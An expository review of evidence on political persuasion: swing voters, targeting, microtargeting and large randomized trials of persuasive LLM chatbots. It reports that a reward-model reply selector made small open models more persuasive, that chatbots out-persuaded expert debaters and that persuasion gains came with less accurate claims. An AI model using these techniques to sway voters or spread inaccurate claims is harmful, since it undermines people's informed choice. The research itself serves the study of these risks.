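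When people know little about the choices on a ballot, forecasts are worse but persuasion is stronger. Contact in ballot-measure campaigns moved vote share by 3.23 points on average. If such a campaign reached half the electorate and its effect lasted, the margin would shift by about 3.2 points. Even if σ were 10 points, which is a guess, that shift would raise the campaign's chance of winning an otherwise even vote by about 13 percentage points. A one-point shift has the same effect in a toss-up where σ is 3 points.

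Campaigns change few votes in experiments, but some elections have been close enough for a few votes to decide them. A lasting effect of half a point on every voter in the country would have reversed the 2016 result but would not have changed the national outcome in 2026. A persuader can expect to raise a candidate's chance of winning by several percentage points in a race that looks even, and by almost nothing in one that looks settled.

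## Swing voters, targeting and tailored messages

A campaign that needs only a few thousand votes in a close race can win without moving the average voter. It can use *targeting*, choosing which people receive a message, or *tailoring*, changing the message to suit its recipient. Both work only if voters differ in how they respond. Some voters do respond differently, but campaigns have trouble predicting which ones, and matching messages to people has produced modest gains at best.

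### Phantom swings in the polls

*Swing voters* are people who could plausibly support either side. They look common in polls. In mid-September 2012, for example, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about 4 points in the polling average. In the week after their first debate on October 3, Romney led in nine of twelve polls, and commentators said he had taken voters from Obama.

Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *The Mythical Swing Voter*, argue that most of that swing never happened. Pollsters typically interview different people each time, so a poll's numbers can move because voters changed their minds or because the mix of respondents changed. The Pew Research Center had Obama ahead by 51% to 42% in September and tied at 46% just after the debate. But the share of its respondents who said they had voted for Obama in 2008 also fell from 47% to 42%, while the share who said they had voted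 for John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. Discouraged Democrats had probably stopped answering surveys, though some respondents may have misremembered their 2008 vote.

To find out, the researchers had to question the same people repeatedly. They ran a daily survey on the Xbox gaming platform and analyzed answers from 83,283 people who had responded at least once before the debate. The panel was 93% male and two-thirds were under 30, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the electorate. When they weighted only by state and traits such as age, sex, race and education, Obama's support dropped six points in the four days after the debate, much as it did in ordinary polls. When they also weighted by the party, ideology and 2008 vote that people had given when they joined, it dropped between two and three points.

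A second panel supports this. The research organization RAND paid a fixed group of 3,666 people to answer its surveys, and about 80% responded, so few could go missing from the results after a bad week for their candidate. Among people who backed one of the two candidates, Obama's support in that panel never fell below 51%, while Pew's polls showed it falling from 55% to 48%. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), a blog post on the same line of research, reports that Republicans became more willing to answer surveys after their 2016 convention and Democrats after theirs.

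People who stop answering surveys might also be less likely to vote, in which case the polls would have detected a real change in who was likely to vote. Gelman and his co-authors call this speculative and point out that by the third debate, Democrats were answering the Xbox survey as often as they had before the first.

### How many voters switch

The Xbox data also include 12,425 people who answered both in the week before the debate and in the week after it. About 3% of them changed their stated choice. Only 0.5% moved from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% moved the other way. The largest group of switchers went from Obama to undecided or a third candidate, and some of them may later have returned to him.

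At those rates, 25,000 people in the hypothetical electorate of 5 million would cross in one direction and 10,000 in the other, a net gain of 15,000 votes. That is less than the 25,000 switches needed to reverse a one-point result, and the shift followed what many commentators saw as the turning point of the campaign. The 0.5% figure is rough because it represents only about 60 people before weighting.

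The count covers two weeks of one race, and more people change sides over longer periods. The national House margin moved almost 17 points toward the Democrats between 2024 and 2026. If that were all due to switching, a net total of about 8% of voters would have changed sides. The true figure is probably lower, because different people turn out in midterms, but it is still likely several times the share who switched sides directly around the 2012 debate. Gelman and colleagues note that panel surveys find many more people changing their answers between interviews, but most of those changes cancel out.

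A fair estimate for a prominent presidential race is therefore that under 1% of voters switch between the major candidates around a big event, while a few percent become undecided or make up their minds. Many more people might vote either way over a full election cycle, but most of that movement happens before the weeks when campaigns do most of their work.

### Swing, persuadable and pivotal voters

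A *persuadable voter* is one whose choice a particular message would change. Many swing voters are not persuadable in this sense, because the economy or a scandal will decide their vote whatever a campaign tells them. In the Xbox panel, the small real shift after the debate came mainly from independents, moderates and people who had not voted in 2008. But independents were no easier to persuade than partisans in the 2016 ad tests, and canvassing does not clearly work better on them either.

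Some persuadable voters are loyal partisans. Hillygus and Shields (2008), in *The Persuadable Voter*, argue that the people most open to a campaign are often *cross-pressured*, meaning that they identify with one party but disagree with it on an issue they care about. A Republican who supports abortion rights is an example. The Oregon mail experiment, which targeted supporters of abortion rights, fits their account. Cross-pressured voters have probably become rarer since then.

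*Political influence through microtargeting* reaches a related conclusion with a formal model in which ads lead voters to learn about their own preferences. Under some empirically estimated conditions, the best groups to target are those that favor the opponent. One intuitive reason is that a campaign that prompts people to reconsider risks losing votes among its own supporters but has few to lose among the opponent's.

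A voter can be persuadable without being pivotal. An undecided, easily persuaded voter in a safe state has almost no chance of deciding a presidential election. Campaigns would most like to find persuadable people who live where the result is close, but they usually know more about where the result is close than about who is persuadable.

### Predicting who will respond

Nobody can observe whether a message changed one particular person's vote, because that person either received it or did not. Researchers can only compare groups, so a prediction of persuadability has to come from an experiment:

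1. The campaign runs a randomized pilot, in which some voters get the message, others do not, and a survey measures both groups.
2. Analysts fit a statistical model of how the effect varies with traits such as age, party and voting history.
3. They apply the model to everyone on the voter list, which gives each person a predicted effect.
4. The campaign contacts the people with the highest predictions, ideally keeping a random comparison group to check that the model was right.

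Working America used a version of this approach in 2016. The gain over contacting people at random depends on how much the true effect varies between voters, s, and on how well the predictions track it, measured by the correlation r, which is 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. If the effects follow a bell curve, then:

**effect among people contacted ≈ average effect + r × s × k**

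The value of k depends on how selective the campaign is, and it is about 1.75 when the campaign contacts only the top tenth of voters. The table applies the formula to a message with an average effect of 0.5 percentage points. The values of r and s are illustrations, not estimates.

| Spread of effects between voters (s) | Weak predictions (r = 0.3) | Good predictions (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.8 | 1.1 |
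| 2 points | 1.6 | 3.0 |

Good targeting can multiply the effect per conversation, which matters a great deal to an organization that pays canvassers, but it adds much less to the total. In the electorate of 5 million, contacting the top tenth at an effect of 0.8 points wins about 4,000 votes, whereas contacting everybody at 0.5 points wins 25,000. Once contact costs almost nothing, as it might with automated messages, the main reason to leave anyone out is that some people would react badly. If s is 2 and r is 0.3, a campaign that skips everyone whose predicted effect is negative gains about 0.57 points across the whole electorate instead of 0.50. With perfect predictions it would gain about 1.07 points, so targeting helps a persuader with unlimited reach much only if the predictions are good.

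### Why predictions fail

The most basic problem is that effects may hardly vary between groups, as in the ad tests by Coppock and colleagues. No model can help if s is close to zero.

Pilots are also noisy. Suppose that a message moves a voting population split evenly between two candidates by 1 point. An experiment that asks each person once how they will vote needs about 78,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual standard of significance. Detecting a difference of 1 point between the effects on two halves of the sample takes about 314,000. Asking people about their views before the message as well as afterwards reduces these numbers, sometimes by a lot, but few campaigns run experiments anywhere near that large. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa (2021) simulated a targeted campaign with five ads attacking Joe Biden. *Estimating the Micro-Targeting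 Effect*, a presentation of the design, puts the first stage at 1,500 people, or about 300 for each ad. With so few people and many traits to choose from, some traits will seem to matter by chance, and a model will treat those chance patterns as real.

Timing is also a difficulty, because a campaign has to run its pilot before it needs the predictions. Kalla and Broockman report that the groups Working America identified early remained persuadable until election day. This is encouraging for targeting, though not all of the evidence comes from randomized comparisons.

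Hersh (2015) argues in *Hacking the Electorate* that campaigns know much less about voters than the publicity about data-driven politics suggests, and that they rely mainly on public records. These records cover age, address, how often a person has voted and, in some states, party registration or race. No list shows whom a person voted for. In Hersh's account, commercial data on shopping and hobbies add little, and campaigns often misjudge whom they are talking to in states that do not register voters by party. Cross-pressured voters are especially hard to find this way, since public records do not include people's views on issues such as abortion.

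Commercial advertisers can target people more easily than political campaigns can. David Rand, a co-author of one of the main studies of tailored political ads, explained why in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*. A company that sells widgets online learns whether each person bought one and can keep improving its targeting, but a campaign rarely gets reliable information about how anyone voted.

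Intuition is probably a poor substitute for testing. Stafford's *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* suggests that campaign staff, who tend to be young and highly political, assume that what works on them will work on swing voters. That would fit Hewitt and colleagues' finding that ads differ in ways that are hard to predict without testing.

### Matching tested ads to people

Campaigns can also use the same method to choose a message for each person, instead of finding the best audience for a single message. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. *Microtargeting* usually means using detailed personal data to tailor messages to small groups or individuals.

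According to MIT News, the study had two stages. In the first, more than 23,000 people saw either basic information about a policy or one of many video ads about it. The policies were the U.S. Citizenship Act, a 2021 immigration bill, and universal basic income. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the responses. They then randomly assigned more than 5,000 new participants to see basic information, a random ad, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model predicted would work best for someone like them. The model used one to four personal traits.

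Ads matched to one trait, such as party, were 70% more effective at moving support for a policy than the best single ad. Matching on more traits added nothing. If Americans responded to political messages in complicated individual ways that the model could detect, using more traits should have increased the gain.

The benefit of matching also varied considerably between the two policies. On immigration, matched ads were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In a second experiment, the researchers chose which of several issues to raise with each person. These matched ads did slightly worse than a single well-tested ad shown to everyone, but better than untested ads. A campaign may therefore get much of the benefit by finding its best ad.

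### Messages written by GPT-4

Producing many versions of an ad used to be expensive for campaigns. A large language model can write a separate message for every voter, and researchers soon tested whether this makes tailoring more effective. The studies below used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in 2023 and is far behind current models.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) recruited 8,587 Americans online. GPT-4 wrote each participant in the main groups a message of about 200 words in favor of a position on digital privacy, sanctions on China, NATO or renewable energy. Some messages drew on one to nine of the reader's traits, from a list of ten that included age, religion, occupation and party. Others were generic, and a third set drew on traits the reader did not have. A comparison group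 read no persuasive message.

Generic messages moved support by 6.20 percentage points on average, correctly tailored ones by 4.83 and wrongly tailored ones by 3.12. The difference between generic and correctly tailored messages is not statistically significant. The interval implied by its p-value runs from about 3.6 points in favor of the generic message to about 0.9 in favor of tailoring, so tailoring is unlikely to have a large benefit. Each extra trait added an estimated 0.13 points, which is also not statistically significant.

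One explanation Hackenburg and Margetts offer is that the strongest argument for a position may be the strongest for nearly everyone. Another is that GPT-4 may misjudge what particular groups believe, or reduce a varied group to a stereotype that its members find unconvincing. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree with critics that the result does not rule out effective personalization, and repeat that a later model or a different method might succeed.

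Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared generic and tailored messages with conversations in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). In May 2024 they ran one experiment with 1,862 people on immigration and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their political views into school. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways: a single generic message, a single tailored message, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview", a counseling technique that asks people to find their own reasons to change.

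Most versions moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points and willingness to vote for a candidate with the same position by a similar amount. Neither tailoring nor conversation did reliably better than the generic message, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. The researchers calculate that they could have detected differences larger than about 1.5 points.

They also compared the versions GPT-4 had written. The wording differed, but one-sentence summaries of the arguments overlapped heavily, so tailoring had changed the presentation more than the argument. This helps the experiment isolate the effect of customization, but it makes the null result weaker evidence about a persuader that uses personal data to find a different argument.

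### Debates with personal data

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to debate either another person or GPT-4 online for about ten minutes. Participants had to argue one side of a question, such as whether students should wear uniforms, regardless of their own view. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

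The study measured how far participants moved toward their opponent's side. With personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with an ordinary human opponent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better 64.4% of the time.

That comparison changes both the kind of opponent and the use of personal data. Without personal data, GPT-4 had an estimated 21.9% advantage over humans, which was not statistically significant. Comparing GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported that difference as significant, with a p-value of 0.04, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdraws the claim because of a calculation error. The estimate is a 48.7% increase in the odds, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%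 and a p-value of 0.07.

The mistake is easy to make for someone who reads only the abstract. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published after the correction, still presents 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data.

The corrected result is suggestive but inconclusive, because each of the two groups had only 150 debates. People who had to argue a side also tended to become more attached to it, in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data. The study may therefore have partly measured how well an opponent keeps people from talking themselves into a position, which is different from persuading someone who reads a campaign message.

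### Why the results differ

Most of the conflict disappears once the studies are set side by side.

| Study | What the persuader used | Comparison | Gain from tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues | Responses of 23,000 people to tested ads | Best single ad | 70% on single policies, none when choosing among issues |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine reported traits, GPT-4 | Generic GPT-4 message | −1.4 points, not significant |
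| Argyle and colleagues | Traits and views from a survey, GPT-4 | Generic GPT-4 message | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six reported traits, GPT-4 in a debate | GPT-4 without traits | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |

The difference in data probably matters most. Tappin's model was trained on evidence from thousands of people about which ads worked on whom, while GPT-4 had only a list of traits and had to guess. Generic messages had an effect of roughly 3 points in Argyle's experiments and 6 in Hackenburg and Margetts's, so a 70% gain would have added about 2 points in the first and 4 in the second. Both studies were large enough to detect that. Argyle's team could have missed a gain of 20% or 30%, though a gain of that size would be hard to reconcile with the other study. GPT-4's guesses were therefore almost certainly less useful than real evidence about how similar people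 had responded. It is not yet known whether a newer model with access to such evidence would do better.

A wrongly tailored message can work less well than a generic one. In Hackenburg and Margetts's study, messages written for the wrong person had about half the effect of generic ones. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found a similar pattern in appeals for donations. Wrongly personalized messages did worst in both of its studies, while correctly personalized messages beat generic ones in only one. If campaigns' records are as incomplete as Hersh describes, such mismatches would be common outside the laboratory.

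Some of the more positive results measure how persuasive people find an ad. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports four studies in which people rated political ads as more persuasive when the ads suited their personality. It estimates that out of 100,000 people who see matched ads, 2,490 more would be persuaded, but it counts people as persuaded if their rating of an ad crosses the middle of a five-point scale. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, report that the advantage survives a pop-up warning. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), which treats ratings and attitude change as separate outcomes because people can find an ad convincing without changing their minds, still describes the evidence on tailoring as mixed.

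There is little direct evidence on how tailored messages affect votes. *Measuring effects of issue-based microtargeted messages on vote likelihood* describes a small field experiment, the first of its kind in Europe, in which a microtargeted message increased vote likelihood. Personalized messages from language models have been tested even less. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly personalized its messages.

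Even if the 70% gain carried over to a presidential race, it would apply to a small effect. A lead of 22 ads per adult moves vote share by about 0.25 points, or 12,500 votes in an electorate of 5 million. Matching would raise that to about 21,000 votes. In a toss-up where forecasts typically miss by 3 points, the ad lead would then raise the campaign's chance of winning by about 11 percentage points instead of 7. This estimate is generous because it applies the best result from policy ads to candidates whom voters already know well.

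## Experiments with persuasive chatbots

A chatbot can argue with thousands of people at once and answer each person's objections as they come up. In the tailoring trials, GPT-4 moved policy opinions by roughly 3 to 6 percentage points. Researchers have since run much larger trials with newer models, some of which moved policy opinions by more than 10 points. Fewer trials have measured opinions of candidates, and the effect on those opinions depends heavily on the election.

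### Candidates in three national elections

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could persuade voters about real candidates around the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) describe it in their commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to the participant's stated preferences. They also ran a similar test on a Massachusetts ballot initiative to legalize psychedelic drugs.

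In the American presidential experiment, a conversation moved people about 2 to 3 points toward the chatbot's candidate on a scale from 0 to 100. In Massachusetts, the shift was more than 10 points. Conversations about policy worked better than conversations about personality, and people who had opposed the candidate moved the most.

Someone who moves from 10 to 13 on such a scale still prefers the same candidate, so a 3-point move is not 3% of the vote. Lin and colleagues therefore also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table compares people who talked to a candidate's chatbot with people who talked to the rival's. The gaps are percentages of all participants in each group, including those who already supported the candidate.

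| Candidate | Gap in stated vote (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, United States | 3.1 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| Trump, United States | 2.2 | 1.0 to 3.4 |
| Mark Carney, Canada | 8.4 | 5.1 to 11.8 |
| Pierre Poilievre, Canada | 9.8 | 6.7 to 12.9 |
| Rafał Trzaskowski, Poland | 9.5 | 4.5 to 14.4 |
| Karol Nawrocki, Poland | 6.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so it overstates the effect of one alone. If both were equally persuasive, one would account for half the gap, or 1.5 points for Harris and 1.1 for Trump. Comparing participants' answers before and after the conversation gives 2.1 and 1.4 points, but without a comparison group. Either way, one conversation changed the stated vote of about one or two Americans in 100.

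The gaps in Canada and Poland were about three times as large, probably because Americans already knew the candidates and had chosen sides. Trump was running for president for the third time, whereas neither Carney nor Nawrocki had run for national office before 2025. This fits Broockman and Kalla's finding that people are more persuadable about candidates they know less about, and the large effect in Massachusetts, where the question was obscure and had no party label. Familiarity does not explain everything, since the chatbot for Trzaskowski, who had narrowly lost the Polish presidency in 2020, did at least as well as the one for the newcomer Nawrocki. However, a chatbot can also help a familiar candidate by criticizing an unfamiliar rival.

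Another possible reason is that Canadians and Poles had more parties to choose from, so more of them could switch without moving to a party with very different views. But Lin and colleagues also asked Poles about a runoff between Trzaskowski and Nawrocki, and the results were similar.

The American chatbots also raised their own side's intention to vote. Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher than those who talked to the pro-Trump one, and the pro-Trump chatbot had the same effect on Trump supporters. At least half of the participants had already put their likelihood at 100%, so most of the gain came from the rest. Neither chatbot discouraged the other side's supporters from voting.

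In Canada, talking to a chatbot that argued for their own side had no significant overall effect on how likely people said they were to vote. Among those who had been less than certain to vote, the reported likelihood rose by more than 5 points. But it fell slightly among Carney supporters who had started at 100%, so some of the rise may be ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice.

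About a third of the effect on Americans' candidate preferences remained a month later. If the effect on stated votes faded at the same rate, a conversation would still shift them by about 0.4 to 0.7 points, which is within the 0 to 1 point range for a sustained ad campaign in a prominent general election. A single conversation may therefore affect the people who complete it as much as weeks of ads affect the people who see them.

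The team also checked thousands of the chatbots' factual claims. Most were accurate, but in all three countries chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. Facts seemed to matter to persuasion in some cases. When the researchers told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, it raised his stated vote by 2.5 points instead of 7.2. The same instruction made no significant difference to the stated vote for Carney or either Polish candidate.

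### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they asked British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argued for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The chatbots ran on 19 models and covered 707 issues. The three experiments included 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations.

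Conversations were about 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. GPT-4o's messages moved opinions by 6.1 points, and its conversations moved them by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's messages moved opinions by 6.9 points, and its conversations by 3.6 points more. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversation, but a 50% gain in their experiments would have been only about 1.5 points, roughly the smallest difference they could detect.

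Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the size of the model, the further training it received, the instructions in its prompt, and whether it had any information about the person it was talking to.

| Change | Gain (points) | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in initial training | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 | 8.6 |
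| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Reward model added to commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.3, not significant | 7.3 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 | 8.5 |

Larger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers gave every model the same later training. The researchers detected no such effect among commercial models, which companies train in different and undisclosed ways. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were thought to be much larger than the newer version of GPT-4o, yet both were less persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equal in size, so the 3.5-point gap in persuasiveness between them probably came from later training. That gap is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing.

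A *reward model* is a second model that scores possible replies. Hackenburg and colleagues trained theirs on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. According to a preprint of the same study, this raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Someone could therefore build a fairly persuasive chatbot even without access to the largest models, or if the developers of those models would refuse their requests.

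No form of personalization added as much as 1 point. The earlier tailoring trials had left open whether a model would do better if it could learn from how similar people had responded. One test here came close to that by giving the reward model participants' initial opinions, their reasons, and details such as age and party, both in training and when it chose replies. Unlike the tailoring trials, these experiments were large enough to show that a small gain exists.

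The instructions given to the model mattered more. The researchers tried eight, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and deep canvassing. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Both methods may still work when people use them, since they may depend on a sympathetic human listener.

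### Information and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the difference between conditions to *information density*, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

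Because the researchers assigned the prompts at random, the prompts clearly caused the differences in persuasion. The number of claims is a less certain explanation, since a prompt that asks for facts also changes the length and tone of the replies. Across prompts, the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion was 0.77, but with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Still, this explanation fits Broockman and Kalla's evidence that campaigns persuade by telling voters something new.

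A language model with web search judged 81% of the chatbots' 466,769 claims to be accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers asked the newer GPT-4o for facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when they did not. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. The reward model cut the accuracy of open models by about 2 points.

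False claims seem to be a side effect rather than the source of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A persuader who wanted to be honest could therefore check the facts without necessarily losing much persuasiveness, though one who did not care about accuracy would have little reason to.

To estimate what a determined persuader could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combination of model, training, prompt and personal data. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. These shifts in opinion are immediate effects, and in the follow-up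 to the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

### Chatbots against expert persuaders

Chatbots could have an advantage over any human persuader because they can write more facts in the same amount of time. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study for the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals in a text chat with either a person or a commercial model, without being told which. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

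The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to champions:

- **Random laypeople** were 132 survey workers chosen to resemble the British population.
- **Tournament winners** were the best 87 of 1,154 workers who had competed in four elimination rounds over three weeks.
- **Elite debaters** were 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the proposals and received pay for about eight hours of research.
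- **Professional canvassers** were 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuader | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
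| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that let them argue with the AI, see how each of their earlier conversations had gone, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims, but their 1-point gain in persuasion was not statistically significant. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

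The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human speed and length. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI had sent 294 words almost instantly. When the AI's replies were cut to about 55 words and delayed by 92 seconds, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between it and the coached debaters was zero, give or take about 1.7 points.

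The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, which supports the idea that AI's advantage comes from information. Participants also felt they had learned less from it and that its arguments were weaker, while their sense of being understood fell only about half as much. But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. The reported increase after coaching implies that the debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they tied with the slower AI. They may have chosen their claims better. The restriction changed both speed and length, so it is unclear which mattered more.

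The comparison was probably somewhat unfair to the humans. They could not paste in prepared text or type while the other person was writing, and canvassers normally work face to face. In a spoken conversation, an AI would have to slow down enough for listeners to follow, and could lose some of its advantage. The results are better evidence about text messages and chat apps than about phone calls or door-to-door canvassing.

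Participants were also about as likely to think a persuader had lied when few of the claims were false as when many were, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants again, a median of ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. The AI's remaining effect suggests that participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since that motive would hardly last ten months.

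### Compared with campaign ads

A chatbot matters to a campaign only if it works better than the methods the campaign already has. Vargiu and Nai write that AI persuasion works on a different scale from political advertising, which they say shifts vote choice by less than one point. The evidence on American presidential votes does not support a difference that large. Ads in survey experiments moved stated votes by 0.7 to 0.8 points, while Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved them by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

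In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with a video on a policy question within one survey. In August 2025, they assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. On immigration, they repeated their earlier comparison between a short video and a chatbot arguing for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants, this time with four chatbots. The chatbots increased support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points and the video by 13.5.

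On the second issue, the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage and moved 13.6% of people to their side. A technical fault replaced the video on this issue with a blank page, so the researchers used an estimate from their earlier study instead. The estimate fell from 9.7 points to 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. Those differences were small, so such a large adjustment makes this comparison less reliable than the one on immigration.

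| Outcome right after the message | One ad (points) | One chatbot conversation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated vote for president, United States | 0.7 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Support for in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 13.5 | 20.3 |
| Opposition to a $15 minimum wage | 5.9 (9.7 unadjusted) | 13.6 |

A chatbot conversation was therefore about one and a half to three times as persuasive as one ad. The first row is the roughest comparison because its figures come from different elections and slightly different questions. Conversations also took longer than ads. The median conversation had seven turns and about 614 words from the chatbot, which would take most people several minutes to read and answer. A campaign could show several ads in that time.

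Newer models seem to be more persuasive than ads. In the team's earlier experiment, Claude 3.5 only matched the immigration video, but in the new experiment every chatbot beat the video. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points on immigration, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8. In November 2025, the researchers ran a second survey with newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and had each chatbot argue against whatever the participant believed. They report that the ranking of the models' developers was mostly the same across issues and sides.

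Their results complicate the case that information makes chatbots persuasive. They used the same fact-based instruction as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues but found no overall benefit. In the first survey, it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7, and the gains for the other three models were within the margin of error. Asking for facts may no longer help a model that already uses plenty of them. The clearest evidence that information matters is still the experiment that slowed the AI down, and the British and American results conflict on how to get a model to use it.

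### Changing opinions and prompting action

A campaign also needs people to act, whether by voting, donating or signing something. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask 14,779 British adults to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Conversations averaged seven minutes.

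People who talked to a persuasive chatbot were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than the control group in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organization behind the petition.

In the first experiment, a chatbot's effect on opinions was almost unrelated to its effect on signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at getting signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that let the chatbot combine all the strategies.

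With so few conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation. They also found that the chatbots mainly changed the opinions of people who did not already support the petition, but mainly got signatures from people who did. Lin and colleagues found a similar split among Americans: persuasion worked best on a candidate's opponents, and encouragement to vote worked best on supporters. A campaign that wants to persuade opponents and turn out supporters would need a different kind of conversation for each.

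Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested donations more directly. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Conversations with the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and conversations with the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and decided again, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either.

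Signing a petition and giving away part of a small bonus are real actions, but they are easy and happen right after the conversation. Voting takes more effort and usually comes days or weeks later. The donation follow-up is therefore a reason not to treat an immediate effect on behavior as a gain in turnout.

### From a paid survey to an election

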